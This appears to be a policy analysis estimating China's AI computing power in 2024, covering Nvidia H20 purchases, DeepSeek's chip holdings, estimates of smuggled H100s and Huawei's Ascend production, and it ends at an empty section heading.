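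Chips other than H20s seem unlikely to have made up a large share of the two biggest customers' purchases. Chinese buyers bought about 960,000 H20s that year, and it is hard to see who would have bought them if these two companies had mainly bought something else. If all their chips were H20s, the two companies bought just under half of the Chinese total, which is about what one would expect.

The headline was less misleading about capacity for serving users, where memory bandwidth matters. ByteDance's 230,000 H20s would have a combined memory bandwidth of 920,000 terabytes per second, compared with 750,000 for Meta's 224,000 chips if those were all H100s.

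In November 2023, the market researcher TrendForce expected ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together to take less than 4% of the world's high-end AI servers in 2024, down from about 6.3% in 2023 (TechPowerUp, 2023). ByteDance and Tencent account for 27% of the chips in the table, but only 5% of the computing power measured in H100e. The difference between counting chips and counting computing power may also explain why the forecast looks badly wrong against the table, although the comparison is rough because TrendForce counted servers across the whole market.

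ByteDance, the largest Chinese buyer, may have owned about 86,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well under half of what Meta bought from Nvidia in that year alone. This guess, based on Omdia's figures, assumes that ByteDance's share of all the chips China had legally bought since 2020 was the same as its share of the H20s sold in 2024, about 24%. Its true share of the earlier chips could easily have been half or double that, and the guess leaves out rented and smuggled chips.

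### The rush for H20s in early 2025

Chinese companies stockpiled again before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, and reports of this buying can make their December 2024 stocks look larger than they were. Klotz, in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, cited a *Nikkei Asia* report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had foreseen in 2024 that a ban would come and had since gathered about a million H20s. That figure seems to include chips that the companies had asked Nvidia to deliver by the end of May, after the restriction took effect.

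According to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. At $12,000 each, that would be about 1.3 million chips. But ChinaTalk's total implies that only about 530,000 arrived between the end of 2024 and the April restriction, so most of these orders seem to have gone unfilled, as the orders for 2024 had. Chen noted in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says* that many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with newer memory, so a higher price per chip may explain some of the gap.

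Chen's article was mainly about a claim in the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* that ByteDance had built up $13.7 billion worth of chips and was selling some to its rivals. If these had all been H20s at $12,000 each, ByteDance would have held 1.1 million of them, more than *Nikkei Asia* gave for all three companies together. Either the stock included other chips or the figure was wrong. ByteDance called the report untrue.

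*Caijing* put Tencent's purchases from ByteDance at about 2 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, enough to buy roughly 23,000 H20s, or 3,400 H100e. That is small compared with either company's stock. But if Chinese companies resell chips to one another, even a perfect record of who bought them from Nvidia would not show who was using them a year later.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's holdings are the best documented of any Chinese lab's, but also the most often misreported. The lab grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI in its trading, and the two share computing resources. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (August 2024), An, Bi and colleagues described the cluster they had built in 2021, before any export controls on AI chips. It had about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each, or 10,000 A100s in all, equivalent to about 3,150 H100e.

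DeepSeek's engineers had built the cluster cheaply. They used the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot, and gave each server one network card, where Nvidia's own A100 server has nine. By their count, they needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320. In their tests, each chip ran at about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's server, and the cluster cost about half as much. The engineers made up for the weaker connections partly with their own software, which combined results from different chips while the chips kept computing.

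The paper also mentions a ByteDance cluster of more than 10,000 chips and an Alibaba network built for H800s. Like the DeepSeek cluster, these are only minimums for what each company had.

DeepSeek next reported a chip count at the end of December 2024, when it said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Some later coverage attached this number to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. TechSpot, for example, wrote that R1 was said to have been trained on 2,048 H800s at a cost of $5.576 million. The 2,048 figure covers only the chips used in one training run, not the rest of DeepSeek's stock, and is less than 2% of the H800s sold to China.

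### Where "50,000 H100s" came from

By then Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, had already given a much larger number. In November 2024 he wrote on Twitter that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper chips and that people should stop acting as if it had only its 10,000 A100s. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, an annotated translation of an interview with the lab's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeated the figure as Patel's best guess. The translation was public by 31 December, when ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it.

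Patel's post gave no breakdown of the 50,000 chips by type, and their total computing power depends heavily on the mix. If they had all been H20s, they would have come to 7,500 H100e, a little over twice the A100 cluster. If they had all been H800s, they would have come to 50,000 H100e, about 16 times the cluster. ChinaTalk's introduction described the chips as "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the A100s, which is an exaggeration even if they were all H800s.

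In January 2025, after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he suspected that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not talk about them because they broke the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously", Sherwood News reported. Wang may have had other sources, but his number is the same as Patel's, with the general name for the chips replaced by H100, the most powerful version that an American reader would know.

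On 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". They believed it had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with orders for many more H20s. If the remaining 30,000 were H20s, the accounts compare as follows.

| Account | When public | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
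| The A100 cluster | August 2024 | 10,000 A100s | 3,150 |
| The V3 training run | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 |
| Patel's post | November 2024 | over 50,000 Hopper chips of unstated type | 7,500–50,000 |
| Wang's claim | January 2025 | 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | January 2025 | 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s | 24,500 |

Adding the old A100s to the last row brings DeepSeek to about 27,600 H100e. This is probably high for December 2024, because Patel and colleagues mentioned orders for H20s, and DeepSeek may not have received them all. The 10,000 H100s are also doubtful, because Nvidia was never allowed to sell that chip to China, and the public part of the article does not explain how DeepSeek got them. Without the H100s and the H20s, the total falls to about 13,000 H100e.

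The cost is another reason for caution. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. ChinaTalk gave High-Flyer's last valuation as $8 billion, so the fund would have spent the equivalent of a fifth of its value on servers for an AI lab with about 150 employees. A founder as committed as Liang might have done that, but one research firm's estimate is limited evidence for spending on that scale.

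The design of V3 is some evidence that DeepSeek did not have a large stock of H100s. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that DeepSeek's decisions made sense only for a lab limited to H800s, because so many of those decisions were ways of coping with slow links between chips. He thought that with H100s the lab would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped much of that work.

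The argument is persuasive against the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, but weaker against a claim of 10,000, which DeepSeek could have been using for something else. It also leaves out the A100 cluster. DeepSeek's engineers chose slow connections for that cluster in 2021 to save money, when they could legally have bought faster ones, and then wrote software to compensate. Their skill at working around slow connections therefore predates the export controls and is not by itself proof of a shortage.

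Leaked minutes of an investor meeting, which circulated online in July 2026, have kept open the question of DeepSeek's H100s. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the minutes quote Liang as saying that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, described the viral comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang. Even if the minutes are accurate, the remark is about what DeepSeek could get in 2026 and doesn't establish what it had in 2024.

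### Liang's account of the shortage

Asked about raising money in a July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been the lab's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ChinaTalk later translated the interview, so English-speaking readers could weigh the remark alongside Patel's figure in 2024.

In the same interview, Liang said that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power. CSIS took this figure as the penalty for using H800s, but Liang attributed a factor of two to less efficient model designs and training methods, and another factor of two to getting less out of the training data. A lab can close these gaps in knowledge without buying more chips, and Liang said that DeepSeek was trying to do so.

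Other details suggest that the shortage was not severe day to day. Liang said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval, and Patel and colleagues noted job advertisements offering unlimited use of tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, so a stock of 27,600 H100e would come to more than 180 per person.

The shortage that Liang described was probably of chips for training larger models. DeepSeek's engineers had written in August 2024 that AI developers needed a cluster of "at least tens of thousands" of chips, because each large model takes thousands and researchers often want to train several at once. By the highest plausible estimate, DeepSeek had that many chips, but they were of four different types and, according to Patel and colleagues, were not all in one place. Its entire stock would have had about an eighth of the computing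 power that Meta bought from Nvidia in 2024. A lab in that position could run many experiments and still be unable to buy enough chips to train a much larger model, however much money its founder had.

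## How many banned chips were smuggled in

Nvidia never had permission to sell the H100 in China, so any H100 that a Chinese company was running there at the end of 2024 had almost certainly been smuggled in. The same is true of A100s that arrived after October 2022 and of H800s that arrived after the second rule took effect a year later. Nvidia recorded these chips as sales to customers elsewhere, so analysts have to rely on what sellers, buyers and prosecutors have revealed.

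The two most detailed estimates of the computing power smuggled in 2024 are 103,000 and 159,000 H100e. Either amount would roughly match the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s that Nvidia legally sold to China that year (144,000 H100e). But the estimates' 90% intervals run from as low as 13,000 to as high as 599,000 H100e. Both estimates were published after 2024.

### What was public by the end of 2024

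The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published its first assessment, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a week after the US government announced the October 2023 rule. The evidence was limited, mainly reports of small sales in Shenzhen's electronics markets and a video of someone with four H100s. CNAS's best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. A companion report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, likewise described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent".

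The CNAS researchers, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, also estimated that a concerted effort could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, although their simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. For 2024, they gave even odds that the number would exceed 12,500. At the start of that year, an outsider had good reason to leave smuggling out of the count, because even 3,000 H100s would have been 2% of the computing power that Chinese companies had just bought legally as A800s and H800s.

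Three news investigations in the summer of 2024 made that harder to justify. In early July the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips. Some offered servers with eight high-end chips for about $300,000 each. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), which summarised the investigation, described the quantities as too small for a tech giant but enough for a start-up or a small research institute.

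A month later Swanson and Fu reported from the Shenzhen market for the *New York Times* in *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*. One vendor told them that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another businessman described a $103 million delivery of servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and showed them photographs and a message from his supplier. The reporters interviewed more than 85 officials, executives and analysts, but wrote that the scale of the trade was unclear.

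C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips. These records are stronger evidence than a vendor's claims, but private companies, which do most of China's AI work, don't have to publish their procurement documents.

Later in August, The Information described a $120 million order from an electrical appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers with eight H100s each.

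| Investigation | What the investigators found | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, July 2024 | More than 70 distributors, of whom reporters contacted 25 | Total sales |
| Swanson and Fu, August 2024 | Nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips, of which 11 gave interviews; one deal for over 2,000 chips | How often vendors made large sales |
| C4ADS, August 2024 | 12 state-affiliated buyers | Private buyers, and a total number of chips |
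| The Information, August 2024 | An order for 2,400 H100s, among other large deals | What share of the trade these deals made up |

The two big orders both work out at about $50,000 a chip, including servers. Different reporters found them through different sources, so the matching price is some reassurance that both groups were describing a real market. Press reports up to that August also included a deal for 4,800 chips, which brings the total for the three largest deals to about 9,200, and any higher figure is an extrapolation.

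A much higher estimate appeared in September 2024, when the *Financial Times* quoted the founder of a Chinese start-up who thought there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. This was one person's guess, though the founder may have been well informed.

### Multiplying vendors by sales

China does not treat selling the banned chips as a crime, so vendors can advertise and outsiders can count the vendors. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, CNAS, June 2025) estimated how many chips were smuggled in during 2024 by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips the average vendor sells in a year.

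They started from the *Wall Street Journal*'s 70 distributors and assumed that the true number could be about half or double that, which gave a 90% interval of 38 to 150. For sales they assumed that the average vendor moved between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Since each range is a matter of multiples, the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the low end times the high end:

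- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- Chips per vendor per year: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Chips smuggled in 2024: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000

Multiplying the two low ends gives about 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. That range is too wide for a 90% interval, because both guesses would have to be badly wrong in the same direction to reach either end. Treating each quantity as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, gives a better interval. The standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.42 for the vendors. For the sales it is about 1.04, if the sales range is a 95% interval, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats it. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 1.12. The 90% interval therefore extends from the midpoint by a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.12), or about 6.3,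 in each direction, which gives 19,000 to 750,000 chips.

Nearly all of the interval's width comes from the sales figure, whose high end is 59 times its low end, compared with 4 times for the number of vendors. Even if there were known to be exactly 75 vendors, the interval would still run from about 21,000 to 650,000. Accurate sales records from a few vendors would therefore have narrowed the estimate far more than further reporting on the number of shops in Shenzhen.

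The sales figure is also the part of the central estimate that is easiest to challenge. When Grunewald and Fist averaged the news reports, they got only about 200 chips per vendor per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would have sold about 15,000 chips. They chose a higher figure because the reports included single deals for thousands of chips and some vendors described monthly orders in the hundreds. A vendor who filled one order for 250 chips every two months would sell 1,500 a year, so their midpoint isn't unreasonable. But they acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which suggests that the typical vendor sold fewer.

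The estimate also depends on what the range describes. The calculation above applies it to the average across all vendors. If it describes individual vendors instead, a few very large ones raise the average to about 2,700 chips, and the same 75 vendors sell about 200,000. Epoch AI compromises by assuming that vendors differ from one another but also have good and bad years together.

Besides these vendors, Grunewald and Fist allowed for a few cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that might buy chips in bulk and send some to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 diverted chips a year. They assumed only a one-in-five chance that this happened alongside the vendor trade in 2024, so it raised their median estimate slightly and the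 upper end of their range much more.

The researchers also checked their estimate against online listings. A search of three Chinese websites, reflecting stock as of December 2024, found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per individual-chip listing. Applied to every listing, those averages imply about 98,400 chips. The apparent match with their estimate is weak evidence because sellers exaggerate, several can advertise the same stock, and some listings were probably fake. The researchers treated the search mainly as evidence that a market existed.

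All the press reports used in the vendor method were public by September 2024. An analyst could therefore have reached a central estimate of around 100,000 smuggled chips that December, but would have had no good way to tell whether the true number was 20,000 or several hundred thousand.

### Scaling up the known cases

The other approach starts outside China, with chips that investigators or reporters say went missing on the way to a legitimate customer. The analyst multiplies the number of chips in these cases by the share of allegations that are true, for which Epoch AI uses a median of 80%, then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light, for which it uses a median of 25%.

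The three large deals known by August 2024 imply about 29,000 smuggled chips (9,200 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25), a quarter of the vendor method's estimate. However, the 25% detection rate is a guess based on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also estimates the share of smuggling that had come to light by April 2026, after prosecutors had had more time. If only 5% had come to light by the end of 2024, the same deals would imply 147,000 chips.

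A low detection rate is believable because, as Grunewald and Fist point out, the Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and a 2024 enforcement budget of $55 million. But smuggling leaves records, and investigators who catch a repeat offender often learn about earlier shipments. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range for the detection rate, from 10% to 80% in its main text, with an upper end of 60% in a note.

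Its list of cases through the end of 2025 totals about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power, and neither was public in 2024.

One case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, US authorities arrested its co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026 and accused them of diverting servers to China in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers were sold to a front company and that most of the servers the company ordered went to China. However, it specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. Since Epoch AI used the case, a Supermicro contractor has been convicted, according to Hart (2026) in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges*.

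Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any Chinese ties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a continuing US investigation and says that Megaspeed has rented chips to Chinese companies and may also have smuggled some.

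These cases matter much less for 2024 than their size suggests. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Supermicro chips and four fifths of the missing Megaspeed chips were B200s, from the Blackwell generation that Nvidia launched only in December 2024. That leaves about 50,000 older chips between the two cases, and some must have moved in 2025. If the allegations hold up, the cases do show that smuggling could run through a few very large buyers, which Grunewald and Fist had thought unlikely for 2024.

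### The estimates for 2024

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate was that about 140,000 banned chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The table uses the slightly different figures that Epoch AI quotes from the same model, because those include a conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Estimate | Published | Chips | 90% interval | H100e | 90% interval |
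|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | June 2025 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | April 2026 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in number of chips because they assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest A100s, while the CNAS model assumes about 67% were H100s or H200s. ChinaTalk's smuggling total uses the CNAS figure for 2024, so it is not an independent estimate for that year.

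The upper end of Epoch AI's interval is less than 7 times the lower end, compared with 46 times for CNAS. The narrower interval overstates how much anyone had learned about 2024 since the CNAS estimate. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the vendor method and the known-case method, which narrows an interval if the two methods' errors are independent. But the methods share some of their evidence, including five cases, several of which rest on what a broker told a reporter. Epoch AI also took its vendor and sales ranges for 2024 from CNAS. It would be safer to keep Epoch AI's central figure but use an interval closer to the CNAS one.

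The estimate of 169,000 smuggled chips equals the number of Hopper chips Google bought from Nvidia in 2024, according to Omdia's count of Nvidia's largest customers. That is a lot for a trade in which the largest deal reported at the time was for 4,800 chips, though not impossible if hundreds of smaller deals went unreported.

If the figure is right, smuggled chips added slightly more arithmetic capacity than the year's H20s but only about a seventh as much memory bandwidth. Smuggling would therefore have mattered a good deal for training but much less for serving users. Grunewald and Fist estimate a lower share, about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Their total for capacity is larger because it includes Huawei chips made from two to three million dies fabricated in Taiwan.

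Epoch AI assigns a third of the year's smuggling, about 52,000 H100e, to the last quarter, because it assumes that smuggled supply lagged Nvidia's H100 production by three months. Some of those chips would still have been in transit between brokers or waiting for installation in December.

### Malaysia's missing exports

Customs records offer a check independent of vendors' statements. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

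Smuggling would produce this kind of gap, because an importer in China breaks no Chinese law by declaring a server with banned chips, but an exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide the server's destination. Part of the gap could have innocent explanations. Trading partners' records often disagree when goods pass through a third port, and not all servers contain restricted chips. Still, it is hard to attribute a $3.2 billion gap to record-keeping alone.

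The gap in the Malaysian figures would cover about 100,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, or 64,000 at the $50,000 that buyers reportedly paid in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for the two years together is 466,000 chips, and the low end of its interval is 211,000. The Malaysian gap accounts for less than half of even the low end, although chips could also have entered by other routes. The gap is strong evidence that more than a few thousand chips were smuggled, but it doesn't establish whether the median is right. The two-year total also doesn't show how many chips arrived in 2024.

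The CNAS paper also makes a much weaker argument based on trade figures. It notes that sales to Singapore reached 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which seems more than the region needs. But that share is based on billing addresses, so it doesn't show where the chips went.

### Orders, fakes and repairs

Smugglers can end up delivering far fewer chips than they first agreed to buy. In one American prosecution, the head of Hao Global pleaded guilty, and his plea agreement, as reported by The Wire China, says he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of them as having reached China, so an estimate based only on the original agreement would have been about four times too high. Other cases were small from the start. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a prosecution involving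 400 A100s, or about 126 H100e, shipped between October 2024 and January 2025.

Both methods risk counting chips twice. A chip that one vendor sells to another appears in both vendors' sales, and one operation can run several online shops. Among the known cases, the chips that the *Financial Times* traced to Chinese resellers in 2025 may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in an overseas data centre serving Chinese customers, they belong with the computing power that China rents, and also counting them as smuggled would add them to the total twice.

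Vendors may also have been selling something other than new H100s. Swanson told the radio programme Marketplace that experts thought counterfeiting such advanced products on this scale would be very difficult, but that some of the chips on sale might be refurbished older Nvidia chips (Marketplace's *Inside China’s “superchip” black market* (2024)). Any refurbished A100s imported legally before October 2022 would already be in the count of legal purchases.

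Nvidia has been more sceptical than any of the researchers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons would be easy to track. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* contrasted this with testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, who told lawmakers, "It's happening". Huang's point about weight applies to Nvidia's newest rack-sized systems, but an eight-chip H100 server weighs only about 130 kilograms.

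A better reason for doubt is that smuggled chips come without Nvidia's support, so their owners may struggle to keep them running. Particle News' *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China* reported in 2025 that repair firms in Shenzhen were servicing up to 500 smuggled Nvidia chips a month. As a crude check, 6,000 repairs a year would imply 120,000 chips in service if about 5% fail each year, as CNAS estimated in 2023 for A100s in heavy use. But the failure rates that CNAS considered for various chips ranged from 1% to 28%, which would imply anywhere from about 20,000 to 650,000 chips. The estimate is for mid-2025 and assumes that the 500 a month covers all such repairs.

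Public records, by contrast, directly confirm very few smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million, that reached China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, that is about 270 to 450 chips. These findings almost certainly understate the trade, as C4ADS acknowledges, but the gap between a few hundred documented chips and an estimated 140,000 shows how heavily the estimate depends on the models' assumptions.

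### Scattered among small buyers

Even if the central estimates are right, no lab could have used all 159,000 H100e of smuggled chips as one machine. The vendors described in 2024 mostly sold dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and the publicly named buyers included universities, research institutes and an appliance maker. CNAS wrote in 2023 that training a frontier model took thousands or tens of thousands of chips. A hundred buyers with a thousand H100s each would add 100,000 H100s to China's total, but no one could train such a model on them unless the buyers pooled their chips or rented them out.

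The appliance company's 2,400 H100s would have formed a more powerful cluster than the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3, and the order for 4,800 would have been more than twice as powerful as DeepSeek's cluster. The public evidence from 2024 includes no smuggled cluster of tens of thousands of chips at any Chinese lab. The 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek would have come closest, if the lab had them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) concerned Blackwell chips and a model still in development in December 2025.

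## How many AI chips Huawei made

Huawei was by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that it produced about 400,000 Ascend 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs that year, equivalent on paper to 180,000 H100s. That is more arithmetic capacity than all the H20s Nvidia sold to China in 2024. Reports at the time made Huawei's production look much weaker. They described a Chinese production line where most chips were defective, and they did not give the number of dies Huawei had obtained from Taiwan, which turned out to be in the millions.

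### From wafer to finished chip

An Ascend chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, builds up the circuits on the wafer layer by layer, and the wafer is then cut into dies. Huawei's foundry in China is SMIC. A packaging plant mounts the working dies beside stacks of HBM on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A 910B needs one large computing die and four stacks of HBM, while a 910C needs two dies and eight stacks.

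Outsiders estimate output by multiplying the number of wafers by the dies on each wafer and by the yield, then subtracting packaging losses. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025) gives most of the inputs. The 910B's die measures 665.61 square millimetres. About 80 dies fit on a wafer with the area of 106, because rectangular dies leave gaps around the circular edge. At a yield of 20%, 16 of the 80 work. CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

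CSIS thought SMIC could process 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, the manufacturing generation used for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. If SMIC used a twentieth of that capacity, or 1,000 wafers a month, for Ascends, it would produce 960,000 dies a year.

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working dies per year | 910Cs per year, after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 192,000 | 72,000 |
| 40% | 32 | 384,000 | 144,000 |
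| 50% | 40 | 480,000 | 180,000 |

If SMIC made only 910Bs, the number of working dies would be the maximum number of 910Bs it could produce. Raising the yield from 20% to 50% multiplies output by 2.5 with the same machines.

The number of wafers is even harder to estimate than the yield. SMIC also makes Huawei's much smaller phone processors. A wafer that yields 16 working Ascend dies could instead yield about 230 to 320 phone processors, so Huawei had a commercial reason to keep the share for AI chips low. If SMIC had given Ascends a tenth of its capacity instead of a twentieth, every figure in the table would double. Readers can therefore infer little about how many chips Huawei made from a report about yield alone.

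### What was public in 2024

In June 2024 the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz reported that the 910B had been in mass production for over half a year and that four out of five chips still had defects. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024), which summarised the report, SMIC had planned to make 500,000 910Bs a year but missed the target because its equipment kept breaking down. Export controls had cut it off from spare parts, foreign maintenance and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that other foundries use for the finest circuits. The older machines SMIC had need more steps, each of which can introduce a defect. The Dutch manufacturer ASML says 7-nanometre circuits take 34 steps with the older machines and nine with extreme-ultraviolet ones.

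Outsiders could treat the missed target of 500,000 910Bs, or about 175,000 H100e, as a rough ceiling on production. Reported demand was far smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January that Chinese technology companies had pre-ordered at least 5,000 910Bs in 2023.

In November, Gao and Wu (2024) reported in *China’s chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* that American restrictions were holding up Huawei's plans for more powerful chips. Two days later, Reuters reported in *US curbs bite, but Huawei aims high with 2025 AI chip plan* (2024) that Huawei had sent out samples of the 910C and planned to start mass production in the first quarter of 2025. Reuters put the yield at about 20% for the 910C and 50% for the 910B.

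Later reports disagreed about yield. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* said that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had doubled in a year to nearly 40%, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). CSIS's sources disputed this and said it was still 20%.

SMIC's phone-chip yields provide a check on these numbers. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. The 910B's die is 4.86 times as large, so its yield on the same production line would be 0.70^4.86, or about 18%. A 50% yield on the 910B would require about 87% on the phone chip, but CSIS put SMIC's phone-chip yield at only 50–70%. The calculation is crude, but it supports the lower figure for dies with no defects.

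A die with a defect may still be worth selling. CSIS suggested that the *Financial Times*'s sources had counted dies that work at reduced performance, and Reuters's sources may have done the same. CSIS thought customers had little interest in such chips, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, most Ascends ship with some computing units switched off. That would fit the wide range of speeds published for the 910B. Perhaps a fifth of SMIC's dies were fully functional and two fifths were usable.

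### The dies from Taiwan

These yield figures all describe SMIC, but in October 2024 it emerged that Huawei had another supplier. TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart a Huawei product and found what looked like a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Freifeld (2024) reported in *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* that TechInsights warned TSMC before publishing and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. The Japan Times (2024) cited a source who identified the product as a 910B.

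TSMC cut off the customer it suspected of passing the dies to Huawei. Taiwanese officials said the customer had been buying from TSMC since before the 2020 rules and had received nothing since 11 October, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since those rules took effect.

These reports did not give the number of dies Huawei had obtained. A reader in December 2024 knew that Huawei had found a way around SMIC's poor yields, but could not tell whether it had one small batch or enough dies for years of production.

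In March 2025, CSIS reported that government officials had told it TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies. That September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) raised the figure to over 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also gives nearly 3 million, made in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. If that money paid for all 2.9 million dies, they cost about $170 each.

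Tom's Hardware disputed the CSIS account, arguing that TSMC had made only the die for the original Ascend 910 of 2019, that SMIC made the newer ones, and that the 910C contained a single computing die. A later teardown, cited by Epoch AI, found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix inside a 910C, so the objection looks mistaken on the main point.

McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, and perhaps all of them. The numbers are consistent with this, though it would be surprising given how many reports there have been about SMIC's production line. Patel and colleagues think Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without TSMC's dies.

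### Estimates of output in 2024

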